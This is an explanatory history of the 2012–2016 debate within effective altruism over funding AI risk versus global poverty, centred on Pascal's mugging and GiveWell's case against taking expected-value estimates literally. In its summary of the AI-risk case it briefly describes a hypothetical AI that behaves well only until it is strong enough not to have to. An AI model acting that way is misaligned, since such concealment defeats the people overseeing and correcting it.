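# Resistance within effective altruism to prioritizing AI risk, 2012–2016

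## Effective altruism and the case for AI risk in 2012

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most, and then put money or working time into it. It formed between 2009 and 2012. Most early members gave to charities that fight disease and poverty in the poorest countries. A sizeable minority thought the money would be better spent on AI risk, the possibility that AI systems more capable than humans will cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. From 2012 to 2016, effective altruists argued over which of these causes (problem areas that compete for money and work) should come first.

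Some people were undecided. During the introductions recorded in *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup* (2012), Nisan Stiennon, who had a doctorate in mathematics, admitted to being confused about whether to focus on existential risk or on charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential.

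### The organisations

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In Oxford, Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income, and in 2012 the pledge was for charities that fight extreme poverty. In 2011, MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and was open to any cause. The two Oxford groups then needed a legal umbrella to pay staff. Seventeen people voted on a name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism", and the whole movement came to be called effective altruism, according to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*.

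The AI side included the Singularity Institute (SI), a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues studied existential risks of all kinds. SI was tiny. Its staff told Karnofsky in an early 2011 interview that it spent about $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

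Anyone who looked up the movement in 2012 would have found mostly work on poverty. That March, in *A Name for a Movement?*, Jeff Kaufman, a member who gave away much of his salary, listed GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and three other groups concerned with giving and aid. He listed no organisation that worked on AI.

Effective altruists had good reasons to focus on global health and poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that if you would ruin a suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you should also give up luxuries to save children dying far away. Since the 1990s, development economists had run randomised trials of health and poverty programmes, so donors could know roughly what their money bought. Ord calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that an academic who lived modestly could pay for some 42,000 cures in a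 lifetime. Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, wrote that GiveWell had spent 2007 to 2011 looking for the best existing organisations and sending them unconditional donations. A small research institute with no measured results was unlikely to come first in that search.

Members' own views were more mixed than the movement's public image. MacAskill (2012), in *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, reported a preliminary survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, in which 61% planned to give to global poverty and 34% to reducing existential risk. That is only about sixteen and nine people, so the percentages are weak evidence. But MacAskill, who had co-founded a charity that asked the public to pledge money to fight poverty, added in the comments that people who start thinking about effective altruism fairly often come to rank existential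 risk at or near the top, and that anyone who takes the arguments for it seriously will find poverty relief "dwarfed" by comparison.

In the movement's first general survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported global poverty as a cause and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. Respondents could choose several causes, so these figures don't show which causes they prioritized.

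### How effective altruists compared causes

Both sides used mostly the same tools, mainly expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can buy bednets that will save 10 lives for certain, or fund a research project that has one chance in 1,000 of saving 100,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected value of the bednets is 10 lives, and that of the project is 1/1,000 × 100,000 = 100 lives, so by this measure the donor should fund the project, even though it will almost certainly fail.

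Now suppose the donor misjudged the odds, and the true chance is one in 100,000. The project is then worth 1 expected life, and the bednets are a much better choice. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by watching one project fail. For AI risk there were no past cases to count, and people's guesses differed by far more than a factor of a hundred.

Since nobody can run this calculation for every charity, effective altruists also apply three rougher tests to a cause. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly. Tractability is how far extra work would reduce the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already gets, which matters because the first people into a field can take the best opportunities. (Giving What We Can's *Choosing a Cause to Support* lists the three as scale, tractability and need for more funding.) Coefficient Giving,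 a grantmaker that began as part of GiveWell, gives the example that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times the research money. Cancer therefore gets about twelve times as much research funding per death, and an extra million dollars may well do more good if spent on tuberculosis.

By 2012 GiveWell suspected that how much good philanthropists do depends mostly on which cause they choose. That May it published a list of four priority causes, chosen mainly for their potential impact and because other philanthropists underinvested in them. Global health and nutrition came first. The list also included global catastrophic risks (risks of worldwide disaster, whether or not it could end humanity), and GiveWell thought work on them could plausibly do at least as much good per dollar as work on global health. Of 82 foundations its staff had examined,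 two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other threat except climate change.

So GiveWell did not object to catastrophic risks as a category. Its stated worry was that it is very hard to tell whether a project meant to prevent an improbable event has worked. The list did not mention AI.

### The case for AI risk

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm, both of the Singularity Institute, summarized the core of the case by saying that sometime in the next century a self-improving AI could become too powerful for humans to stop, which could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours. The case for donating requires several more steps, and the full argument has six premises.

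1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, is possible this century.
2. It would be very powerful.
3. Its goals would be harmful by default.
4. Work done early can change the outcome.
5. Few people are doing that work.
6. The future at stake is vast.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) made most of this case on the Institute's behalf in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI, so nobody could be confident that one would arrive within a few decades. They also granted that the field's founders had badly underestimated the difficulty in 1956. But that error didn't show that human-level AI would never arrive, and with stakes this large they thought it best to plan for the possibility. The first premise therefore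 requires only that human-level AI be too probable to ignore.

The claim about power goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than us at all such tasks could design a still better machine, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion. Whether this would really happen depends on the returns. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrowed a number from nuclear physics, k, which in a uranium pile is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Above 1, the reaction grows; below 1, it dies away. For AI, k stands for what a system gets back when it spends its intelligence on improving itself, and Yudkowsky sketched three cases:

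- With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose that an amount of work w improves the system by only log(w), and that the system reinvests the gain to get log(w + log(w)), and so on. For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the first figure is 6.908 and the second is 6.915, after which the sequence barely moves.
- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Things change faster than ever before, but people have some chance to react.
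- With k well above 1, the first system to get there rewrites its software, acquires more hardware and leaves everyone behind.

Yudkowsky argued that AI self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that human ancestors became much more intelligent without evolution needing exponentially more time for each step, and that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to speed up their own neurons, whereas an AI could speed up its own thinking. He also called the question open. If self-improvement petered out, the case for AI risk would fail almost entirely, while gradual improvement would leave part of the case intact but make early work less urgent.

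The premise about goals matters because a powerful AI is not necessarily dangerous. The danger Yudkowsky and colleagues described was indifference, and they dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction. Human survival takes scarce resources, and an AI might have other uses for them. An AI could pursue nearly any goal more effectively by harvesting all the available energy, and it might behave well only until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. Programmers couldn't just write in a list of good values, because human values are complicated, we can't see most of that complexity by introspection, and they change. The paper's example is an AI with the explicit values of 1800, which might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

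In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed addressing AI risk through work whose benefits would compound: theory about systems that can rewrite themselves and keep the same goals, models of how AI might grow, better forecasting, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race. They hoped to establish what an AI was trying to do, not to prove that its actions would turn out well. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could show that it was searching for winning positions, but not that it would beat Kasparov. They also said that the Institute was too small to do all this research and hoped to get others started.

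The last premise rests largely on Bostrom's earlier calculation that the number of possible future lives is astronomical. But even a donor who cares only about people now alive has some seven billion lives at stake.

### GiveWell's first remarks on the Singularity Institute

GiveWell first commented publicly on the Institute in June 2010, because its followers kept asking about it. In a post of a few lines, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor, but he was open to changing his mind and planned to attend its annual conference.

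In the comments, Paul Crowley asked whether, for someone who values total utility, even the best charity for people alive today could match one that slightly reduced existential risk. Karnofsky agreed that, taken literally, it could not, but saw "an enormous gulf" between that statement and the conclusion that donors should fund existential risk charities. He would have valued a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1%. But he had discussed many proposals and was not convinced that any of them did more for human survival than ordinary good works, which leave the world with more resources and more capable people.

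He was also bothered that the arguments sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. He thought projects with tangible results in the short or medium term were more accountable, because those results could be used to correct them.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that cutting existential risk by 1% would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people who already exist. He compared a donor to a voter in a swing state. In some of these states, a single vote has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and he argued that such low odds alone don't make voting irrational. An effort with the same odds of achieving the 1% cut would lower existential risk by one in a billion. He found it plausible, though he couldn't show it, that a lifetime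 of effective donations would do at least that much.

A one-in-a-billion chance of saving seven billion people saves seven lives in expectation, and a committed donor could probably save more than that with bednets. Beckstead argued only that such a bet is not absurd, and he allowed that other options might have a higher return. An argument that the bet is better than bednets would have to assume better odds or count the lives of future generations.

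Karnofsky replied that he was willing to act on small probabilities if he trusted them, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no sense of the Institute's chance of success, other than that it seemed very unlikely, so he could not comfortably place it above any threshold. He argued that investing on that basis would mean giving in to a Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dictates an absurd choice. Beckstead thought one could at least set a lower bound. He had no idea how likely copper was to do really well in 30 years, for example, but would put the probability at one in a thousand or more. Karnofsky conceded that "different conclusions follow" for someone confident that the Institute had better than a 0.01% chance of success.

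In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the Institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with harmful goals was an existential risk. But he doubted the team and the approach, and wanted to see achievements that outsiders could judge. The staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They also rejected, as he did, the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify donations, and said that other people made it on their behalf. In January 2012 Karnofsky reaffirmed all three points of his post, and that May he published a long essay against funding the Institute.

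### Who resisted, and which premise they doubted

The resistance came from members who had joined to fight poverty, from GiveWell's staff, and later from journalists and academics who liked the movement's work on global health. Many of them accepted, as Karnofsky did, that extinction would be terrible. In a comment on the 2010 post, Robert Daoust wrote that he fully supported work against existential risk but preferred charities for people alive now, because their benefits are actual and risks are only risks. Ian Turner worried that a charity set up to prevent the end of life might cause it. Karnofsky complained that most people who did not support existential risk charities were too dismissive of them.

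These critics doubted different parts of the case, and someone can hold one of the objections below while accepting nearly everything else.

| Objection | Premise in doubt | What the critic can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is a Pascal's mugging: a huge payoff excuses a negligible chance | That a vast future gives donors a reason to act on tiny probabilities | Every claim about AI itself |
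| Rough expected-value estimates deserve little trust | That early work has a large expected effect | That AI is dangerous |
| The Singularity Institute is the wrong group to fund | That this group's work improves the outcome | AI risk as a cause |
| Donors should back interventions with a measured record | That early work can change the outcome; for some critics, also the weight of future people | That extinction would be terrible |
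| AGI is too distant or too poorly understood to work on | That AGI is possible this century, or that early work can change the outcome | The size of the stakes |
| Technologists favour AI risk because it flatters them | None directly; the doubt is about the judgement of those who make the case | Any of the premises, on independent grounds |

Hardly anyone disputed in 2012 that few people were working on AI risk, and GiveWell's own count of foundations supported this. Effective altruists also disagreed about how to present the cause, and some who accepted the whole case for it still thought it was a mistake to open with AI when talking to newcomers.

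## The charge that AI risk was a Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a mistake that he did not know how to keep out of an AI. In 2010, Karnofsky told commenters that funding the Institute on unknown odds would mean giving in to a Pascal's mugging, and critics used the term against Yudkowsky's cause for years afterward.

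### The thought experiment

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

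You would assume that the stranger is lying, but the argument depends on how sure you can be. On one formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Magic powers take many bits to describe, so the threat starts out extremely improbable, but the number of victims takes very few. If going from three arrows to four takes ten more bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write down. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the number of victims, then outweighs everything else you care about.

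Yudkowsky's concern was with AI, not charity. He worried that an AI built to maximize expected utility would act on the result of this calculation, even though a person would dismiss the mugger's threat. He had no satisfactory solution, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with ordinary arithmetic. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a reward the next day. Pascal values the 10 livres in the wallet at one happy day. He puts the chance at one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be worth one happy day in expectation, the same as the money in the wallet. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 happy days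 in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger can overcome any fixed, nonzero probability by promising enough. If paying costs c and the chance of the payoff is p, the offer has positive expected value once the promised payoff is larger than c/p. If a sceptic makes p a million times smaller, the mugger can offset this by promising a million times more.

Baumann (2009), replying to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*, pointed out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. Earlier in the conversation, Pascal had allowed one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would return ten times the money, but a much smaller chance that he would return 2,000 times as much. If the probability falls faster than the prize grows, bigger promises make the offer worse. Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions of huge numbers is a reason to think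 the probability doesn't always fall that fast.

A person can also refuse the mugger without giving up expected value reasoning. Enormous payoffs may be possible, but the mugger has given hardly any evidence that paying him is the likeliest way to get one. Some other being might reward people who keep their money. Someone who refuses for this reason can still fund work on AI risk, as long as there is some real evidence that the work helps.

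### Bostrom's calculation

The closest thing to a Pascal's mugging in the serious literature on existential risk is a passage in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom begins with a cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives, which assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years and that each lives a century. He calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

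He then considers a civilisation that settles space and runs minds on computers, which he thinks could contain at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right, and supposes that someone reduces existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The multiplication goes as follows:

- 10^52 lives × 1/100 = 10^50 expected lives.
- A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20.
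- 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. Calculated from his own inputs, it should be ten billion times larger.

The slip works against his own case, so it doesn't weaken his conclusion. But an argument that gives the same answer when a factor of ten billion goes missing is an odd guide for donors. Karnofsky had complained in 2010 that the case for existential risk charities sounded as though it would be equally good whatever the facts, and that is nearly true of this passage, since almost any number for the reduction in risk leads to the same advice.

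The problem arises when someone adds to Bostrom's argument a claim he did not make, that a donation to a particular group surely reduces existential risk by at least 10^-20 because nearly everything does. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses this reasoning to ask a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a tiny chance that buying the drink affects it, rather than on magic.

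Carl Shulman, one of Yudkowsky's co-authors in 2010, made a similar point about vaccines. If vaccinating children in Africa improves humanity's long-run prospects even slightly, a vast future multiplies the value of vaccines too. He guessed that vaccination might be a billionth as cost-effective as work aimed directly at existential risk, but probably not 10^20 times worse. So donors can't decide where to give from the size of the future alone. They also need evidence about how much more likely one project is than another to change the outcome.

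### Two different accusations

In May 2012, Karnofsky said the Institute's supporters often told him that even if its case was weak and its staff unimpressive, its goal was so important that a tiny probability of success would justify a donation. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging.

People who called AI risk a Pascal's mugging could mean that AI safety work had almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe, or that nobody should act on tiny probabilities, even correctly estimated ones. A critic can hold either view without the other. For example, someone can refuse to pay muggers and still think AI safety work has a 5% chance of saving the world. A person who would pay muggers can also decline to fund the Institute because another project has better odds.

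Confusing the probability of catastrophe with the probability that a donation would prevent it led to bad arguments. Defenders would reply that the risk of catastrophe was at least 10%, but that figure doesn't measure what a donation achieves. Critics would call the whole subject a mugging because the stakes were so large. Yudkowsky had objected to this in March 2009. According to a summary of his post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a large potential payoff does not mean the probability of getting it is small. The journalist Dylan Matthews and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over small probabilities again in 2015, after that year's EA Global conference.

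### Whether the probability is tiny

The Institute's leaders themselves rejected the "even a tiny chance" argument and thought the chance was substantial. In an online exchange with the science fiction writer Greg Egan, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly built AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10%. He said that if someone could show the odds were under 1%, he would drop AI from consideration until people had dealt with more realistic dangers. One reader offered to bet against him at 1,000 to 1, though nobody could collect if humanity died out.

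In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that people who stake their lives on odds of 1 in 10,000 nearly always fail, however large the prize. He argued that there should always be some other danger to work on with equal stakes and better odds. But he also thought that sceptics made up their small probabilities. His example was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in the 1930s dismissed as a "remote possibility" the chain reaction that makes nuclear weapons possible. When Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

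Yudkowsky questioned the low probability itself, where many people would take Fermi's exchange with Rabi as a lesson in multiplying a low probability by a large impact. He thought Fermi had no physical grounds for a figure as low as ten per cent, and suspected Fermi would have said one per cent, or one in 10,000, if he had seen Rabi's answer coming. A rule of ignoring small probabilities is dangerous if people can also make them up. One easy way to do so is to list everything that must go right for a plan to work, multiply the probabilities together, and leave out other ways the plan could succeed.

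This is a fair warning, but people can invent large probabilities as well, and the Institute's supporters had an obvious motive to. One talk in support of its work multiplied four guesses:

| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
| Humans eventually build AI | 80% |
| AI without safeguards would kill us | 80% |
| We manage to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason that we manage | 30% |

The product is about 7.7%. Yudkowsky thought several of the numbers were wrong, and suspected that the speaker had unconsciously picked some of them to sound reasonable. But he pointed out that 7% is not a Pascalian probability, since people start internet companies at similar odds. He said he would disown any argument for the Institute that gave it no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world.

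A critic in the same discussion objected that, for a donor, the 30% in the last row would have to be the chance that humanity survives if this organisation is funded and dies out if it isn't. No donor, the critic argued, could be that confident in a choice of charity. The critic had a point. The first three rows multiply to about 26%, and most of the disagreement between the Institute and its critics was over the fourth, for which nobody had any data. Replacing the 30% with one in a million lowers the total to about one in four million.

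The Institute's sympathisers noticed the gap too. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reader of the forum Less Wrong who had already read the standard papers asked what the estimate rested on and how anyone was defining success. So the Institute's leaders had a good answer to the charge that they were arguing from tiny probabilities, because they plainly weren't, but a much weaker one to anyone who thought the probability was in fact tiny.

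### One donor's share

Even if the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a serious effort could reduce it, one person's donation would change the odds by only a minute amount. The charge of Pascal's mugging might therefore still apply to individual donations.

Yudkowsky rejected the charge. He applied his rule against chasing tiny probabilities to whole projects and whole lines of history, not to each dollar. He argued that when a large effort either succeeds or fails, dividing its probability of success among its contributors always leaves each with a tiny share. Work on AI risk would be a Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion.

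In a hypothetical example, a billion-dollar research programme cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which saves an expected 70 million of the seven billion people now alive. If each dollar does about equally well, a donor who gives $1,000, a millionth of the total, lowers the risk by one in 100 million and saves 70 lives in expectation. The donor will almost certainly never make the difference, but the same is true of most voters. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* uses voting, as Beckstead had, to argue that the case for such causes is not fundamentally different from the case for more mundane ones.

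Safety engineering also tries to prevent unlikely disasters. Buildings collapse at a rate of perhaps one per million structure-years or less, and any single inspection does little to keep the rate that low. Yet *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people praise thorough inspectors rather than ridicule them.

Unlike paying the mugger, these actions can succeed when many people take them. One voter is unlikely to decide an election because so many others share the work, but a million voters together can decide it. Pascal's odds are long because the mugger's story is probably false, and the mugger would still almost certainly have no magic powers if a million people paid him.

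AI safety donors can't tell which of these positions they are in. Voters know that officials count the votes, and they can estimate roughly how often races are close from past results. In 2012 nobody knew whether a billion dollars of AI research would lower the risk by one percentage point, by a millionth of that, or not at all, and some critics thought the Institute's work might raise it. If the Institute's theory had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being relevant to real AI systems, every donor to it was making the same bad bet. The comparison with voting shows that contributing a small share to a promising effort is reasonable, but Karnofsky doubted that this effort was promising.

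### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

Some people would not act on Bostrom's 10^-20 even if they were certain it was right. The opposing view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that however small the probability and however good the safe option, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Most people find this absurd, but it has proved hard to avoid.

One way out is to lower the probability you assign to any story in which you hold enormous power. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested it in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. If the lives of N people depend on one person's choice, only about one person in N can be in that position, so your starting probability of being that person should be around 1/N. This cancels the N in the payoff, so the mugger gains nothing by claiming that more lives are at stake.

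Yudkowsky explored this penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and found a serious fault in it. Even if the mugger performed a spectacular miracle in front of you, you would still have to conclude that he was almost certainly lying, because nothing a human can see is strong enough evidence to overcome odds of 3^^^3 to one. Someone who applied the penalty could therefore never discover that they did hold such power.

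The penalty is less severe for AI risk, where good evidence can overcome it. Odds of 10^52 to one correspond to about 173 bits of evidence, and anyone who records 173 coin flips ends up believing in a sequence that was initially at least that improbable. The penalty still means that a donor needs evidence, and the size of the future cannot be that evidence.

Beckstead discussed the problems with ignoring small probabilities in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), and later analyzed them with Teruji Thomas in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, so he offers 100 years at 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. After 50,000 trades, you hold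 a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

Although each trade looked sensible, the result looks mad. You can avoid it by refusing one of the trades, but then you turn down a prize ten times larger because the odds fall by a tenth of one per cent. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept one of these two positions or the mad result, and all three are uncomfortable.

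If value has a ceiling, you must sometimes refuse a much larger good because its odds are somewhat lower. Suppose the value of n people living good lives is 1 − 1/n², which never reaches 1. Ten people for certain are worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of 3^^^3 people is worth about 0.9, so you should choose the ten. This stops the mugger, but it also gives up a 90% chance of an unimaginably large good. Formulas that approach the ceiling more slowly can avoid this result, but any ceiling means refusing some similar bets.

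Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends the simplest alternative, treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. He sets his own at about one in two quadrillion. That excludes the one-in-10-quadrillion chance in Bostrom's mugger story and the 10^-20 in Bostrom's calculation, but not the one-in-a-billion reduction in existential risk that Beckstead's donor might achieve. A threshold high enough to exclude the donor's chance, such as one in 10,000, would also imply that voting is pointless for nearly every citizen. People who want to use a threshold against AI risk therefore need to explain why it doesn't count against much else that they approve of.

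Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) goes further and argues that we should accept the absurd-sounding view because the alternatives are worse. One of his objections to the alternatives is that if extra value counts for less as the total grows, whether a donor should fund bednets or research can depend on how many happy lives people lived in ancient Egypt, which nothing the donor does can affect.

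Others have looked for a principled point at which to stop following expected value. Christian Tarsney's *Expected Value, to a Point* (2025) sets out a weaker rule, which is never to choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that this rule usually agrees with expected value, because we are very uncertain about how much value the world contains regardless of what we choose. When the case for an option depends on a tiny chance of an extreme payoff, however, the rule permits people to decline. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) instead continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and they consider how far this would help him plan against future muggers.

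That worry about mistakes is closer to what bothered GiveWell. Karnofsky's formal objection was that rough estimates should be adjusted heavily toward one's prior beliefs, a separate argument that doesn't require rejecting expected value. The philosophers' dispute matters most for donors whose entire case is a payoff like 10^52 lives multiplied by odds like 10^-20, and much less for those who think AI safety work has a fair chance of protecting the seven billion people already alive.

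### Whether the future is worth that much

A Pascal's mugging depends on an enormous payoff, which most participants in this debate took for granted. Yudkowsky thought seven billion was a "stupidly low number" to use for the stakes, because the value of future galaxies far exceeded that of everyone now alive. The philosopher David Thorstad, formerly of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has since argued that this value may be far smaller than it looks. If the risk of extinction is high, as many people who worry about extinction believe, and remains high, humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to realize most of that value.

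*High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts from a simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and each century we survive is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% per century, which is roughly what some pessimists believe about ours, the future is worth 4v. Removing all the risk from this century raises that to 5v. The gain is v, and it would be the same if r were 0.1%. When the risk is high, reducing it now does more good, but we will also probably die out soon afterwards, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

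In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad made a related complaint about Bostrom's figures. Cutting the total risk by a millionth of a percentage point is a much bigger change than it sounds. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century. Someone who puts this century's risk at 10% or 20%, and expects later centuries to be much the same, is therefore asking for an enormous improvement in safety.

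Avoiding this conclusion requires believing that we live in a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will later fall close to zero for good. If the risk is 20% this century and one in 10,000 in each century afterwards, surviving this century is worth about 10,000 centuries, and halving this century's risk is worth about 1,000 centuries. Thorstad doubts the usual arguments for such a drop, including the hope that settling space would make us safe. People who worry about AI have another argument, that a powerful AI with good goals could protect us from every other danger. That would restore the astronomical payoff, but the case would then depend on another strong claim about AI.

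If Thorstad is right, the stakes shrink to roughly the people alive today and a few generations after them. That is still many lives, but few enough that a thousandfold error in the odds can reverse the choice between AI safety work and bednets. In 2012, estimates of those odds differed by more than that.

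## GiveWell's argument against taking expected-value estimates literally

A donor can accept expected value as the right goal and still refuse to act on a rough estimate of it. Karnofsky defended this position in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011). He argued that donors should make a Bayesian adjustment, moving any estimate of how much good a donation does toward their prior (what they already believed about donations), and moving it further the less reliable the estimate is. If he was right, someone could turn down Pascal's mugger without choosing a threshold below which probabilities don't count.

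### The method Karnofsky opposed

He called his target the "explicit expected-value" approach. Someone using it multiplies several rough figures to estimate the value, V, of each dollar given to a programme. They admit that V is unreliable, but treat it as the expected value because, they say, it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the charity might waste 75% of its money, they multiply V by 25% and find that the result is still excellent.

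Karnofsky's examples included the argument that even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction justifies a donation, but several had nothing to do with extinction. In one, from 2010, William MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, argued for a deworming charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. A reference work on disease control put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) averted. MacAskill assumed that the rest of the budget achieved nothing, which raised the cost to 3.40/0.74, or about $4.60. That was still slightly better than the most optimistic figure for treating tuberculosis, so he thought donors could give without knowing what the other 26% did.

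People who take expected-value estimates literally rank options by estimated value and ignore how well grounded each estimate is. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. By this method, you should let the child drown. Knowing little about an option may even make it more likely to rank first. There are always more people you know little about than people you know well, and your guesses about strangers vary more, so your highest guess will probably be about a stranger.

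Karnofsky also argued that people who took expected-value estimates literally would have little reason to check them. He imagined people trying to control the weather because the estimated payoff was higher than for anything else they could do. A sceptic would struggle to justify spending money to find out whether it worked, even though people most need sceptical inquiry when they commit heavily to something on little information. Charities would have an incentive to announce that they run the programme with the highest estimate, and then to disclose nothing that might lower the figure.

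Karnofsky trusted these informal objections more than the mathematics he then presented. He expected to keep opposing the method even if the mathematics turned out to be flawed, unless someone could answer the objections.

### Restaurants and beers

One restaurant has three reviews on Yelp averaging 5 stars. Another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second restaurant more, but if you rank restaurants by their average rating, the first one wins.

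BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with this by in effect giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with v real reviews averaging R therefore scored (v × R + 10 × 3.66)/(v + 10). If Yelp used the same numbers, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70. With a hundred 5-star reviews and no others, the new restaurant would score 4.88.

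The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews over one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed it had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when it lowered the number. In the restaurant example the choice hardly matters, because the old restaurant wins even with a single imaginary review. It matters much more when every option has little evidence behind it, as is true of most charities.

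### The model

Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky used a more general model. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

Choose units in which the average action is worth 0 and the standard deviation among actions is 1. The prior is then a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone calculates that a donation is worth X, and the error in that calculation is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Amodei's result is that the best combined estimate is the average of the two means, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the calculation gets a weight of 1/s², so:

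adjusted value = (1 × 0 + X/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²)

For an estimate of 10, the adjusted value is 8 if s is 0.5, 5 if s is 1, and about 0.1 if s is 10. Donors can take a precise estimate almost literally but should give a very rough one almost no weight.

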